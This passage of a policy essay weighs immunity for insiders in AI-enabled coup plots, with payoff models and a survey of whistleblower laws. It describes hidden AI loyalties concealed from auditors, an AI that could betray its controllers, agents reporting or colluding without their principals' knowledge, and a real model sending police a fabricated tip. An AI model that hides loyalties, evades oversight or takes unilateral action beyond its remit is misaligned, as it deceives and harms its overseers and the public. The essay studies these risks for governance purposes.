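Reporting with full immunity is worth 0. If *V* is 300, *F* is 100 and the plot has a 50% chance of success, the part in square brackets is 100, so staying is worth 100 − 200*q*. Staying is better than reporting until *q* passes 50%. If the plot has a 90% chance of success, the part in square brackets rises to 260 and the threshold rises to about 72%.

| Offer and odds of success | Staying, if nobody else reports | Reporting | Reporting is better once *q* passes |
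| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immunity, 50% | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Immunity, 90% | 260 | 0 | 72% |
| Immunity plus a reward of 100, 50% | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Immunity plus a reward of 100, 90% | 260 | 100 | 44% |
| Immunity, but the authorities may not believe the report, 50% | 100 | −40 | 70% |
| Immunity, but the authorities may not believe the report, 90% | 260 | −72 | 92% |

If the plot has a 50% chance of success, a reward of 100 equals what a loyal member expects from it, so any doubt about the others makes reporting the better choice. If the chance is 90%, the reward would have to be 260 to have the same effect.

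In the last two rows, the authorities believe a report only 60% of the time. If they dismiss it, the plot continues, and plotters who win would impose a loss of 200 on the person who reported them. When the plot has an even chance of succeeding, this risk gives reporting an expected loss of 40 (0.4 × 0.5 × 200).

In those rows, *q* includes only reports that the authorities believe. If a member has just one partner, and the authorities would be as likely to doubt the partner's report as the member's, *q* can't exceed 60%. At even odds, loyalty is then the better choice even for a member who is certain that the partner will report.

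Heavier penalties help less when the plotters expect to win. Doubling the penalty to 200 lowers the threshold for immunity alone from 50% to 20% when the plot has a 50% chance of success, but only from 72% to 56% when it has a 90% chance.

All of this assumes that members care only about their own average payoff, that anyone who decides to report gets there first, and that a report the authorities believe always stops the plot. It also assumes that immunity covers everything the reporter did and that the reporter loses no friends and keeps their career. Most of these assumptions make the offer look more effective than it would be, though leaving out conscience makes it look less effective.

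A member who takes immunity gets a payoff of zero, the same as someone who never joined, so the offer lets members undo the decision to join. People who joined deliberately presumably expected more than zero from the plot, so the offer should appeal mainly to members who have changed their minds, or who drifted in through small steps and never really decided to join.

Immunity could also make joining a plot more tempting by giving recruits a way out, as leniency can for cartels. Suppose a plot is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of success, and a recruit learns which only after joining. Without immunity, joining is worth 100 on average if the partner is completely loyal. If only the recruit could use the offer after bad news, joining would be worth 130. But if both members get the bad news and rush to report, each has an even chance of being first, and joining is worth 105. The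 extra temptation is small because the partner has the same way out.

### What plotters expect of each other

If each of the others has an independent 5% chance of reporting, *q* is 14% with three others and 51% with fourteen. If the power grab has an even chance of success, immunity would therefore persuade a calculating member to defect from a group of fifteen, but not from a group of four.

The difference matters most if a few people would report on principle. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of being such a person, and the rest do whatever is best for themselves. Without immunity, the self-interested members of both groups keep quiet, because confessing would bring the full penalty. The chance that somebody reports is then 19% in the group of four and 54% in the group of fifteen. With immunity, the self-interested members of the larger group report too, so exposure becomes certain.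 Those in the smaller group still keep quiet, so the chance there stays at 19% unless immunity also makes principled people more willing to report.

Real plotters are unlikely to decide independently, because they choose people they trust and tend to hear the same news. In the extreme case, the only thing that would turn any member might be an event that turns them all, with a 5% chance of happening. Then *q* is 5% however many people take part.

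Whether immunity breaks up a plot also depends on what its members believe about each other. If all four members of a plot expect loyalty, staying is worth 100 to each, so they all stay. If they all expect the others to report, staying is worth −100, while reporting gives each a one-in-four chance of immunity and is worth −75 on average, so they all report. In both cases, their expectation proves right. Offering immunity makes it possible that everyone reports, but a plot whose members all expect loyalty is as stable as before.

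In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan about a similar pattern in military coups, drawing on Singh's book. A coup leader may call the top officers together, announce that they have all agreed to the coup, and wait. Some officers may have made no commitment, but when nobody objects, each takes the others' silence for support.

A chief executive could use the same tactic on a handful of senior staff. A published promise of immunity would weaken it somewhat, because each of them would know that the others could safely defect, and that a colleague who stayed silent might be planning to call a lawyer.

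### Why AI could favour loyalty

A plot that needs fewer people has fewer people who might defect. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked six hours for every hour employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, 2026). About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time that month (International Business Times, *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor*, 2026). Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

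These figures describe legitimate work, and a company that relies heavily on agents may still employ thousands of people. But they suggest that a secret project that once needed fifteen engineers might need only four. Employees outside the plot may also notice less, since Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

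Building a private army is the extreme case. Nobody has been able to do it in secret, because it takes many people and a long time. Davidson and colleagues expect that AI able to design and manufacture weapons could remove both obstacles.

Some of the remaining helpers may not know what they are helping with. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a chief executive wants to make his company's AI systems secretly loyal to him. An AI system does the technical work, but he needs extra access to the company's computers. He tells a few compliant employees on the security and alignment teams that he is secretly investigating spies, and they grant the access. Those employees have no reason to seek immunity while they believe the story, but they could be valuable witnesses if they later realised what the access was for.

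Offering immunity to members of a conspiracy can help against small groups, but it can't stop someone who plots alone, because there is no partner to accept the offer. The project's team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI systems don't seize power themselves. Their estimate is higher when they include small groups.

AI could also make plotters more confident of winning. Davidson told Filan that secretly controlling 10% of a country's military AI systems might be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself, makes a coup by hacking military systems feel much nearer. That route still depends on armed forces widely deploying fully autonomous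 weapons. But a potential reporter will judge the chance of success from inside the plot, and someone with exclusive access to a powerful system may know of capabilities that outsiders don't.

Fear of an outside investigation could be weak too. A cartel leaves traces in prices and customers complain, whereas a hidden loyalty might leave no sign until someone uses it. Davidson and colleagues warn that auditors may miss one if their own AI tools are weaker than the company's or if the company limits what they can inspect. Even if an engineer truthfully reported a hidden loyalty, investigators might test the system and find nothing wrong, leaving the engineer unable to prove it.

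How far an insider can rely on a promise of immunity depends on who leads the plot. If it is a company's chief executive, prosecutors and courts are outside the plot and have strong reason to honour the deal. If it is the head of state, the prosecutors may work for the person the insider is accusing. If the authorities would believe the report only 30% of the time and the plot is 90% likely to succeed, reporting brings an average loss of 126, more than the full penalty of 100 for staying in a plot that somebody else exposes. Reporting would then be the worse choice even for an insider who was certain that another member would expose the plot.

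### Why someone might still talk

All these arguments are weaker early on, before AI can do most of the secret work. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed, because it took so much technical work. AI has advanced a lot since then, so that judgement may be out of date. But by Anthropic's own figure, Claude still leads only about a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

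The opportunity to defect may be short. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive first considers secret loyalties in July 2027 and orders them in August.

Helpers also have reason to doubt that they would be rewarded if the plot succeeded. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, and so have had to keep at least some of them content. Davidson and colleagues point out that a ruler with sufficiently advanced AI could replace everyone, including the closest allies. If a helper sees a 50% chance of being discarded with nothing, success is worth 150 on average instead of 300. The threshold for reporting then falls from 50% to 20% when the plot has a 50% chance of success, and from 72% to 56% when it has a 90% chance. AI that makes helpers less necessary therefore reduces the number of people who could report the plot, but gives each of them more reason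 to do so.

The leader might try to reassure the helpers by making the AI systems loyal to the whole group. That could work if the helpers could check whom the systems were loyal to, but a leader who can hide a system's loyalty from auditors can probably hide it from the helpers too.

Even the leader can't be sure that the AI is loyal. The AI Futures Project observes that an AI system helping a chief executive seize power looks the same from the outside as one that is using the executive and will turn on them later. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report by Davidson and colleagues says that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust AI systems with power and can't easily use people to control them, which would make it much easier for a disloyal system to keep that power.

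Suppose the plot has a 90% chance of defeating its human opponents, but only a 60% chance that the AI then hands power to the plotters, so their overall chance of success is 54%. If betrayal by the AI is no worse for them than an ordinary failure, the threshold falls from 72% to about 54%. An engineer who worked on the system and knows how poorly anyone understands it might put the odds even lower.

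Some people would report without doing this kind of calculation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 26 of the 30 seem to have had a moral motive, though many also had other motives. Between six and ten had been complicit in the wrongdoing. Money might have been the sole motive in only one case, but only four whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

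The sample contains only people who reported successfully and became well known. It therefore shows that guilty insiders sometimes act on principle, but not how often. Beri and Baker also recorded what these people had to overcome:

| Discouraging factor | Present | Absent | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 12 | 5 | 13 |
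| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |

Immunity directly addresses only legal consequences, the least common of these four fears. The table probably understates how much legal consequences matter, because it leaves out anyone who stayed silent for fear of prison. The other fears were also well founded, since between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation and at least four received death threats.

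Half of the 30 first reported the wrongdoing inside their own organization, and most of those later went outside it. If the chief executive is leading the plot, an internal report could warn the plotters and give them time to discredit the insider. Most of the 30 first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, which could be far too slow for a plot as fast as the one in the scenario.

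Immunity has a reasonable chance of breaking up a company plot while the plot still needs a dozen or more people who know they are part of it, its success is in doubt, and honest officials are in charge. It would probably do little to split three or four close allies who already have a decisive lead, and even less if one of them is the head of state.

### AI systems as reporters

If AI systems replace the human helpers, there are no human helpers to serve as witnesses. Davidson and colleagues propose setting up AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* goes further, arguing for giving AI systems a general drive to act for the good of society, partly to reduce the risk of extreme concentrations of power.

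*AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay about AI systems that work inside AI companies, describes how these systems could report misconduct. An agent doing ordinary research already reads code, files and staff messages. In one example, an agent asked to speed up a training process opens a permissions file and finds that an outside account can reach unreleased models. It discovers that the employee who assigned the task gave the account this access and also turned off security alerts. The agent reports the evidence through the company's whistleblowing channel without telling the employee.

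Reporters like this could make immunity more effective for the people involved. In the group of four, *q* was 14%, below the 50% needed. If the company's AI systems had an independent 42% chance of detecting the plot and convincing the authorities, the total chance of a report would reach 50%. Calculating members would then start to do better by reporting, provided they could do so before the AI did.

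But the plotters will try to use systems that don't report. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project's scenario has his own unmonitored model, which never refuses a request and keeps no records. AI reporters are therefore most useful if nobody, however senior, can get such a model without other people's agreement. The company could also sabotage the reporting channel. The essay suggests giving agents a private workspace where suspects can't see their notes, but a disloyal AI system could also use that workspace to scheme.

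Idowu and colleagues propose offering immunity to the AI systems themselves. If agents colluded, for instance on prices, the first to abandon the scheme and hand over its records would escape any penalty and keep or improve its score, while later reporters would benefit less. The researchers also suggest "shadow" agents, which would take no part in the market and would earn their score only by spotting hidden coordination.

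This might work on agents that developers train to maximize a score, but it fits a power grab poorly. An AI system loyal to one person isn't weighing a share of the prize against a prison sentence. Its owner could also delete it, or restart it from an earlier copy with no record of the plot. Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that threats lose their force when someone can easily reset or copy an agent, and that agents may collude without knowing it. Whether an AI system reports a coup will probably depend much more on its training than on any promise made to it.

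So far, AI companies have not wanted their models to do this. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that the model sometimes reported wrongdoing when placed in an organization that was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic called this behaviour unintended and advised against using its models in settings that might provoke it.

False reports are one reason for caution. On 18 July 2026, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page didn't describe a suspect. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited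 creating accounts and making purchases, among other things, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar incidents had minimal real-world impact.

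The model wasn't trying to expose a crime, so the incident is weak evidence of how a system trained to report would behave. But it shows that an AI system can send the police a plausible, unfounded accusation. It also shows that a tip can go unread for months, which would be disastrous if the tip were a true warning of a coup.

Even a low error rate could produce many false reports. If 30,000 agents each had a one-in-10,000 chance of making a false report on any given day, they would make about three a day, or 1,100 a year. A well-staffed office could handle that many. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, and 47 whistleblowers received an award, according to Beri and Baker. The greater danger is that officials get used to false alarms and stop taking reports of coups seriously, including those from people. Plotters could also plant evidence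 so that an honest AI system accuses their opponents.

It is therefore safer to use an AI report to start an investigation than to treat it as proof. The investigation could still start a race to defect among the human plotters. A plotter who learns that investigators are asking about the company's models has a new reason to fear that a colleague will talk first, as a cartel member does after a raid.

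## What an immunity rule for AI insiders would need

An engineer who wanted to be the first to defect today would find many laws that protect her job but almost none that would keep her out of prison. Suppose she works for an AI company in California. At the chief executive's request, she gave a private account access to an unreleased model, then left that account out of the records she prepared for an outside auditor. She now suspects that he wants the model to obey him alone.

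### What current laws and proposals offer her

California's SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, forbids large AI developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A bloodless seizure of power might not meet either one. Late amendments also narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing serious safety risks, which may exclude engineers.

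An older California law would probably help her more. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the think tank LawAI, calls it the most important existing protection for staff at leading AI companies, because it covers workers who report a violation of any law to the government or internally. SB 53 extends that law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the reporter every month and share summaries with its officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The company must withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it, but the engineer may not know which other executives are in the plot.

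Both California laws restrict employers but not prosecutors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added sections to the state's business, government and labour codes, but none to its Penal Code.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would do more for her career. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would protect employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider this its most important feature. An employee who won a retaliation case could get her job back with double back pay, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection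 Act*. The bill does not promise that she won't be prosecuted for her own part in what she reports.

One federal law grants immunity, but only for reporting. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The engineer could therefore show a prosecutor the company's confidential code, but she could still face charges over the account. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends immunity "with respect to protected disclosures", which has the same limit.

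The EU's whistleblower directive has this gap too. It protects people from retaliation and from liability for revealing what they needed to reveal, but it leaves their other conduct to ordinary criminal law. It requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give a substantive answer within three months. The EU AI Office, which oversees the most powerful AI models, runs a reporting channel specifically for AI.

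In September 2026, New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin unveiled a package of AI bills, one of which would also give whistleblowers a share of the fines recovered from AI companies (Cattan, 2026, *NYC Lawmakers Propose Financial Rewards for AI Whistleblowers*). Menin saw the package as a city stepping in where the federal government had failed to act (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). She also encouraged insiders to come forward, confidentially if they wished (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to the bounties, arguing that they would combine with lawsuits and penalties to create "substantial litigation risk" (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*).

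| Law or proposal | Status | Main benefit to the reporter | Shield from prosecution for taking part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Protection from retaliation | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in August 2026 | Reinstatement and double back pay | No |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | In force | Immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | In force | Protection from retaliation, deadlines for a reply | No |
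| New York City bill | Proposed | A share of fines | No (a city can't bind state or federal prosecutors) |

### How guilty insiders differ from typical whistleblowers

Beri and Baker's study of 30 well-known whistleblowers suggests that the engineer would also need job and career protection. Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and about half suffered damage to their careers. Most acted at least partly on principle, but at least a third also seem to have held a grudge, so a rule requiring pure motives would exclude many useful witnesses.

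Only four of the 30 informants in the sample sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker think the number is low partly because anonymous informants seldom become famous enough to enter such a sample, and they still recommend anonymous reporting.

Immunity complicates anonymous reporting, because prosecutors can't promise it to someone they can't identify. The engineer's lawyer could report on behalf of an unnamed client and later give her name to a judge under seal. Even that would do little to hide her in a small plot. The median organization in the sample had about 38,000 employees, but if only four people know of a plan, the other three will quickly guess who talked.

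Most of the 30 people in the study had no crime to confess. Their fear of retaliation and their doubts that anyone would act should apply at least as strongly to guilty insiders, whose colleagues are accomplices with a lot to lose. Guilty insiders are less likely to share their moral motives, since a plotter has already gone along with the plan for a while. The study has no data on whether immunity would change a guilty person's mind, so it is much better evidence for protecting careers and identities than for offering immunity.

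### Which acts the promise covers and which prosecutors it binds

The engineer may not have committed a crime. American law punishes people who conspire to overthrow the government by force, but a plan to take control through software might involve no force until the last day. Opening the account on the chief executive's orders might be legal, while misleading the auditor might be fraud. Bullock and Arnold raise a similar doubt about a company that hides dangerous test results. Perhaps no law clearly forbids this, but an enterprising prosecutor might still win a conviction after a disaster.

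The rule should therefore describe conduct instead of listing offences. It could cover any crime a person committed by hiding an AI system's loyalty, giving someone secret control of it or deceiving the people who oversee it, as part of a plan to take power illegitimately. The engineer could then come forward without working out which crime, if any, she had committed.

If none of these acts were crimes, immunity would be worth nothing to her. Lawmakers would therefore also need to ban the most dangerous preparations, such as secretly building an AI system to serve one person. The ban should require an intent to deceive those responsible for overseeing the system, because a broader ban could cover ordinary business secrecy.

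Broad immunity could also let someone escape punishment for an unrelated crime, such as selling the model to a foreign government, by calling it part of the plot. The rule can limit this by covering only acts that served the plot and that the person seeking immunity fully discloses. Most legislatures would also want to exclude killings and other serious violence.

The promise then has to bind everyone who could charge her. A deal with one federal prosecutor wouldn't stop California from bringing its own case, and a military officer could face a court-martial. Congress could solve most of this. In *Ullmann v. United States* (1956), a case about compelled testimony on national security, the Supreme Court accepted that a federal immunity law could also bar state prosecutions.

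States could reasonably object to losing the power to punish crimes against their own residents. They would lose little if only the first reporter got full immunity, because they could still charge everyone else. That power would be especially valuable if a president led the plot, since a president can pardon accomplices for federal crimes but not for state ones.

If Congress doesn't act, California could pass its own rule, which would matter because most companies that develop the leading American models have their headquarters there. But the engineer could still face federal charges.

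### Where the report goes and what it must contain

If the engineer reports internally, she could warn the plotters and also lose her place as the first to come forward. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the Justice Department's 2024 pilot program for corporate crime lets a company report itself up to 120 days after an internal complaint and normally avoid prosecution, even if the employee reached the department first. An immunity rule for insiders should protect her place whatever the company does.

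A report to the Attorney General is risky if the president leads the plot. The federal whistleblower bill would protect reports to several outside recipients, including regulators, law enforcement and any member of Congress. An immunity rule could use a similar list, add the federal courts and state attorneys general, and take effect as soon as any of them receives a qualifying report. An engineer who reported the plot would then not need approval from an official who might be part of it.

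More recipients mean more chances of a leak, which could warn the plotters or expose valuable AI secrets. The recipients would need a shared secure system and staff who understand the technology. Ganz and Koch recommend such expertise for any agency that handles AI reports. The recipients would also need enough staff. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has only 30–50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year.

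If every official channel seems compromised, the engineer's last resort is to go public. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosures in American law because doing so would be unprecedented. Yet in the same month they joined Gitau and Sayidali in recommending such protection where official channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. A plot by the head of state is the clearest case for that exception. The protection needn't cover publishing the model itself or details that would help others misuse it.

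The engineer has only a suspicion, so she needs a marker like those antitrust authorities give companies. Her lawyer could name the company and describe the concern in a sentence or two. Cartel members commonly get 30 days, but a plot as fast as the one in the AI Futures Project's scenario could advance a long way in that time. A marker of perhaps a week seems more suitable, with a duty to report any immediate danger at once. European authorities have three months to give a substantive answer, which would be far too long here.

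A short marker could push frightened people into reporting things they have misunderstood. Independent advice would help. Ganz and Koch mention Third Opinion, a service through which insiders can anonymously ask outside experts about a concern without revealing confidential information. The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative runs it.

The rule should require only evidence that a participant can realistically provide. The engineer knows who requested the account, when, and where to find the logs. If immunity depended on investigators finding a hidden loyalty in the model, or on a conviction, she could lose it because other people failed. Immunity should depend on her giving a truthful, complete statement with details that investigators can check.

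An easy standard might attract vague stories from people who want to escape punishment for their own crimes. Limiting immunity to the acts a reporter discloses discourages this, because a vague confession then gives little protection.

### Leaders, later reporters and the deadline

Excluding everyone near the top from immunity would weaken the incentive to report first and could rule out the people best placed to stop a plot, as Wilkinson was. A company's security chief should therefore qualify on the same terms as an engineer.

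The person who would end up in power is a harder case. Full immunity would let a chief executive recruit 20 people, watch the plan go wrong and escape punishment by informing on them. But a leader who would gain nothing by stopping might as well continue. A fixed reduction, say half the sentence, for a leader who ends the plot before the attempt would give him a reason to stop while still punishing him. Many people would object to offering a would-be dictator anything, and courts would sometimes struggle to decide which of two partners was the leader.

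Later reporters can confirm the first account and may know about parts of the plot that the first reporter never saw. But rewarding them reduces the incentive to report first. If the full penalty is 100 and the first reporter gets full immunity, halving the second reporter's penalty shrinks the gap between them from 100 to 50. A guaranteed cut of a third would keep the gap at about 67. This cut should go to everyone who adds something useful before the attempt.

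Full immunity should end when the attempt begins, so that plotters can't wait to see who is winning. In an ordinary coup, the attempt begins when troops leave their barracks. The start is harder to identify when plotters use AI, because a model with a hidden loyalty might run in government offices for months before anyone exploits it. One workable cut-off is the first use of an AI system to seize the powers of government or stop officials from exercising them. Most plotters wouldn't know exactly when that would happen, so they would have a reason to report early.

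The drawback is that a government may need defectors most once the coup has started. A separate rule could still guarantee a reduced sentence to anyone who then helps stop it, for instance by handing over passwords.

A second deadline that runs from the day the insider learned of the plan would probably do more harm than good. The engineer was drawn in gradually, and a court could easily decide that she should have understood the plan months earlier.

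### Replacing what the reporter loses

Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. Several years' worth of equity can be much more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which later backed down.

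Double back pay under the federal bill might not fully replace lost equity, because the case law on unvested shares is unsettled, according to Gitau and colleagues. Even complete protection from retaliation might not be enough, because if the engineer reveals that her chief executive planned a coup, the company could lose most of its value and her savings would disappear. Once investigators had confirmed the main facts, a public fund could pay her what her equity was worth just before she made the report.

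Giving informants a share of fines, as in New York City's proposal, suits this situation less well, because a plot stopped early might produce no large fine. Beri and Baker suggest giving AI whistleblowers more than the SEC's 10–30% if sanctions alone don't provide enough incentive. They would keep the reward below the full sanction, because otherwise an informant and a wrongdoer could break the law together, collect the reward and split what was left after paying the fine.

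Replacing an insider's lost equity won't outweigh the prospect of a share in running a country, but it removes one reason for a wavering participant to stay silent. However, a guilty engineer might receive millions, which would anger the public and let defence lawyers argue that she invented her story for the money. Tying the payment to what she lost, rather than to how many people she helps convict, weakens that argument. Money might also crowd out moral motives, though Beri and Baker report conflicting experimental evidence.

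Compensation is little help to a foreign engineer who has to leave the country. Losing a sponsored job can end the right to stay in the United States, and admitting a crime can also cause immigration problems. Beri and Baker suggest using S visas, which the US grants to some informants. The immunity rule should guarantee that people who report can stay at least until the case is over.

### How plotters could exploit or resist the rule

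A rival company or political faction could use the rule to make a false accusation. Beri and Baker argue that the success rate of false reports is what matters. Suppose real plotters face a 60% chance of punishment and false reports expose innocent executives to a 20% chance. Staying honest then lowers an executive's risk by only 40 percentage points instead of 60, so the law deters less.

False accusers who claim immunity would have to identify themselves, confess to a crime and give details that investigators could disprove. They should lose their immunity if they lie. These conditions might not stop a leader from planting evidence against opponents, and a president could arrange a false report of a coup to justify emergency powers. Officials should therefore need independent evidence before they arrest anyone or claim new powers.

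An easy way out could make joining a plot less frightening, though that effect was small in the earlier example. The payment is a greater danger, since it could attract people who join or invent a plot to expose it, as rewards did in the experiments. Recruiters should therefore lose the payment. They often know the most, so they should keep the immunity unless they were the intended ruler.

Participants could also use the threat of reporting as leverage. The engineer might demand a larger role in return for her silence, or threaten to report the chief executive if he breaks his promises, as in Buccirossi and Spagnolo's bribery example.

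The threat only protects payments due before the takeover, and confiscating what the engineer received would make those payments less attractive. Cancelling her immunity would probably backfire, because anyone who had made such a threat would then have no safe way out of the plot.

Careful leaders would respond to the rule by recruiting only old friends, telling each recruit less and monitoring recruits' messages. They might also require every recruit to commit a violent crime that immunity doesn't cover. Guaranteeing defectors a shorter sentence for those crimes would give recruits more reason to defect, but it would also mean some leniency for violent people.

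Stricter vetting slows a plot down because it rules out skilled people whom the leader doesn't know well. But immunity is least likely to split the groups that still form. The best response is to make reporting easy for innocent staff too, since they may notice a strange request without knowing what it is for.

Leaders can also make rival promises, such as a fortune, a senior post or a pardon. They could keep most of these promises only if the plot succeeded, and no court would enforce them. A president's promise of a pardon is more serious, because a president who stayed in office after a failed attempt could still keep it. But the pardon wouldn't cover state crimes, and the president couldn't issue it until the accomplice had committed the federal crime.

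The company might also offer to pay for the engineer's lawyer, as the criminal bosses in Richman's account did for their subordinates. Public money for independent lawyers would let her ask about the immunity rule without alerting her employer.

### A standing law or individual deals

Prosecutors can already offer immunity case by case. Such deals can be secret and can fit a particular person's needs, as Cicero's arrangement with Curius did. But the engineer would have to approach a prosecutor without knowing the terms, and her accomplices would have little reason to suspect that she could get a deal. A published law removes both problems, so it can create distrust among conspirators even if none of them uses it.

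A statute is also harder to withdraw, because an engineer who meets its conditions can ask a court to enforce it against a prosecutor who changes their mind. In the earlier example with even odds of success, a 30% chance that the promise fails and she faces the full penalty would raise the threshold for reporting from 50% to 65%.

Written rules still leave room for discretion. Federal law sets SEC whistleblower awards at 10–30% of the money collected in qualifying cases, but the total paid fell steeply to $60 million in fiscal year 2025. The law firm Debevoise cites closer scrutiny of claims as one explanation. An immunity law should therefore make as few conditions as possible depend on an official's judgement.

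Individual deals would still be useful for people who know something vital but don't meet one of the conditions. The statute could set a guaranteed minimum and let prosecutors offer more. Neither kind of promise would give much protection under a president who had stopped obeying the courts.

The law could affect who joined a plot only if legislators passed it before the plot began. Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress adopted its main protections for whistleblowers in finance only after the Enron scandal and the 2008 crisis. A much narrower bill on AI whistleblowers was still pending in Congress 15 months after Grassley introduced it.
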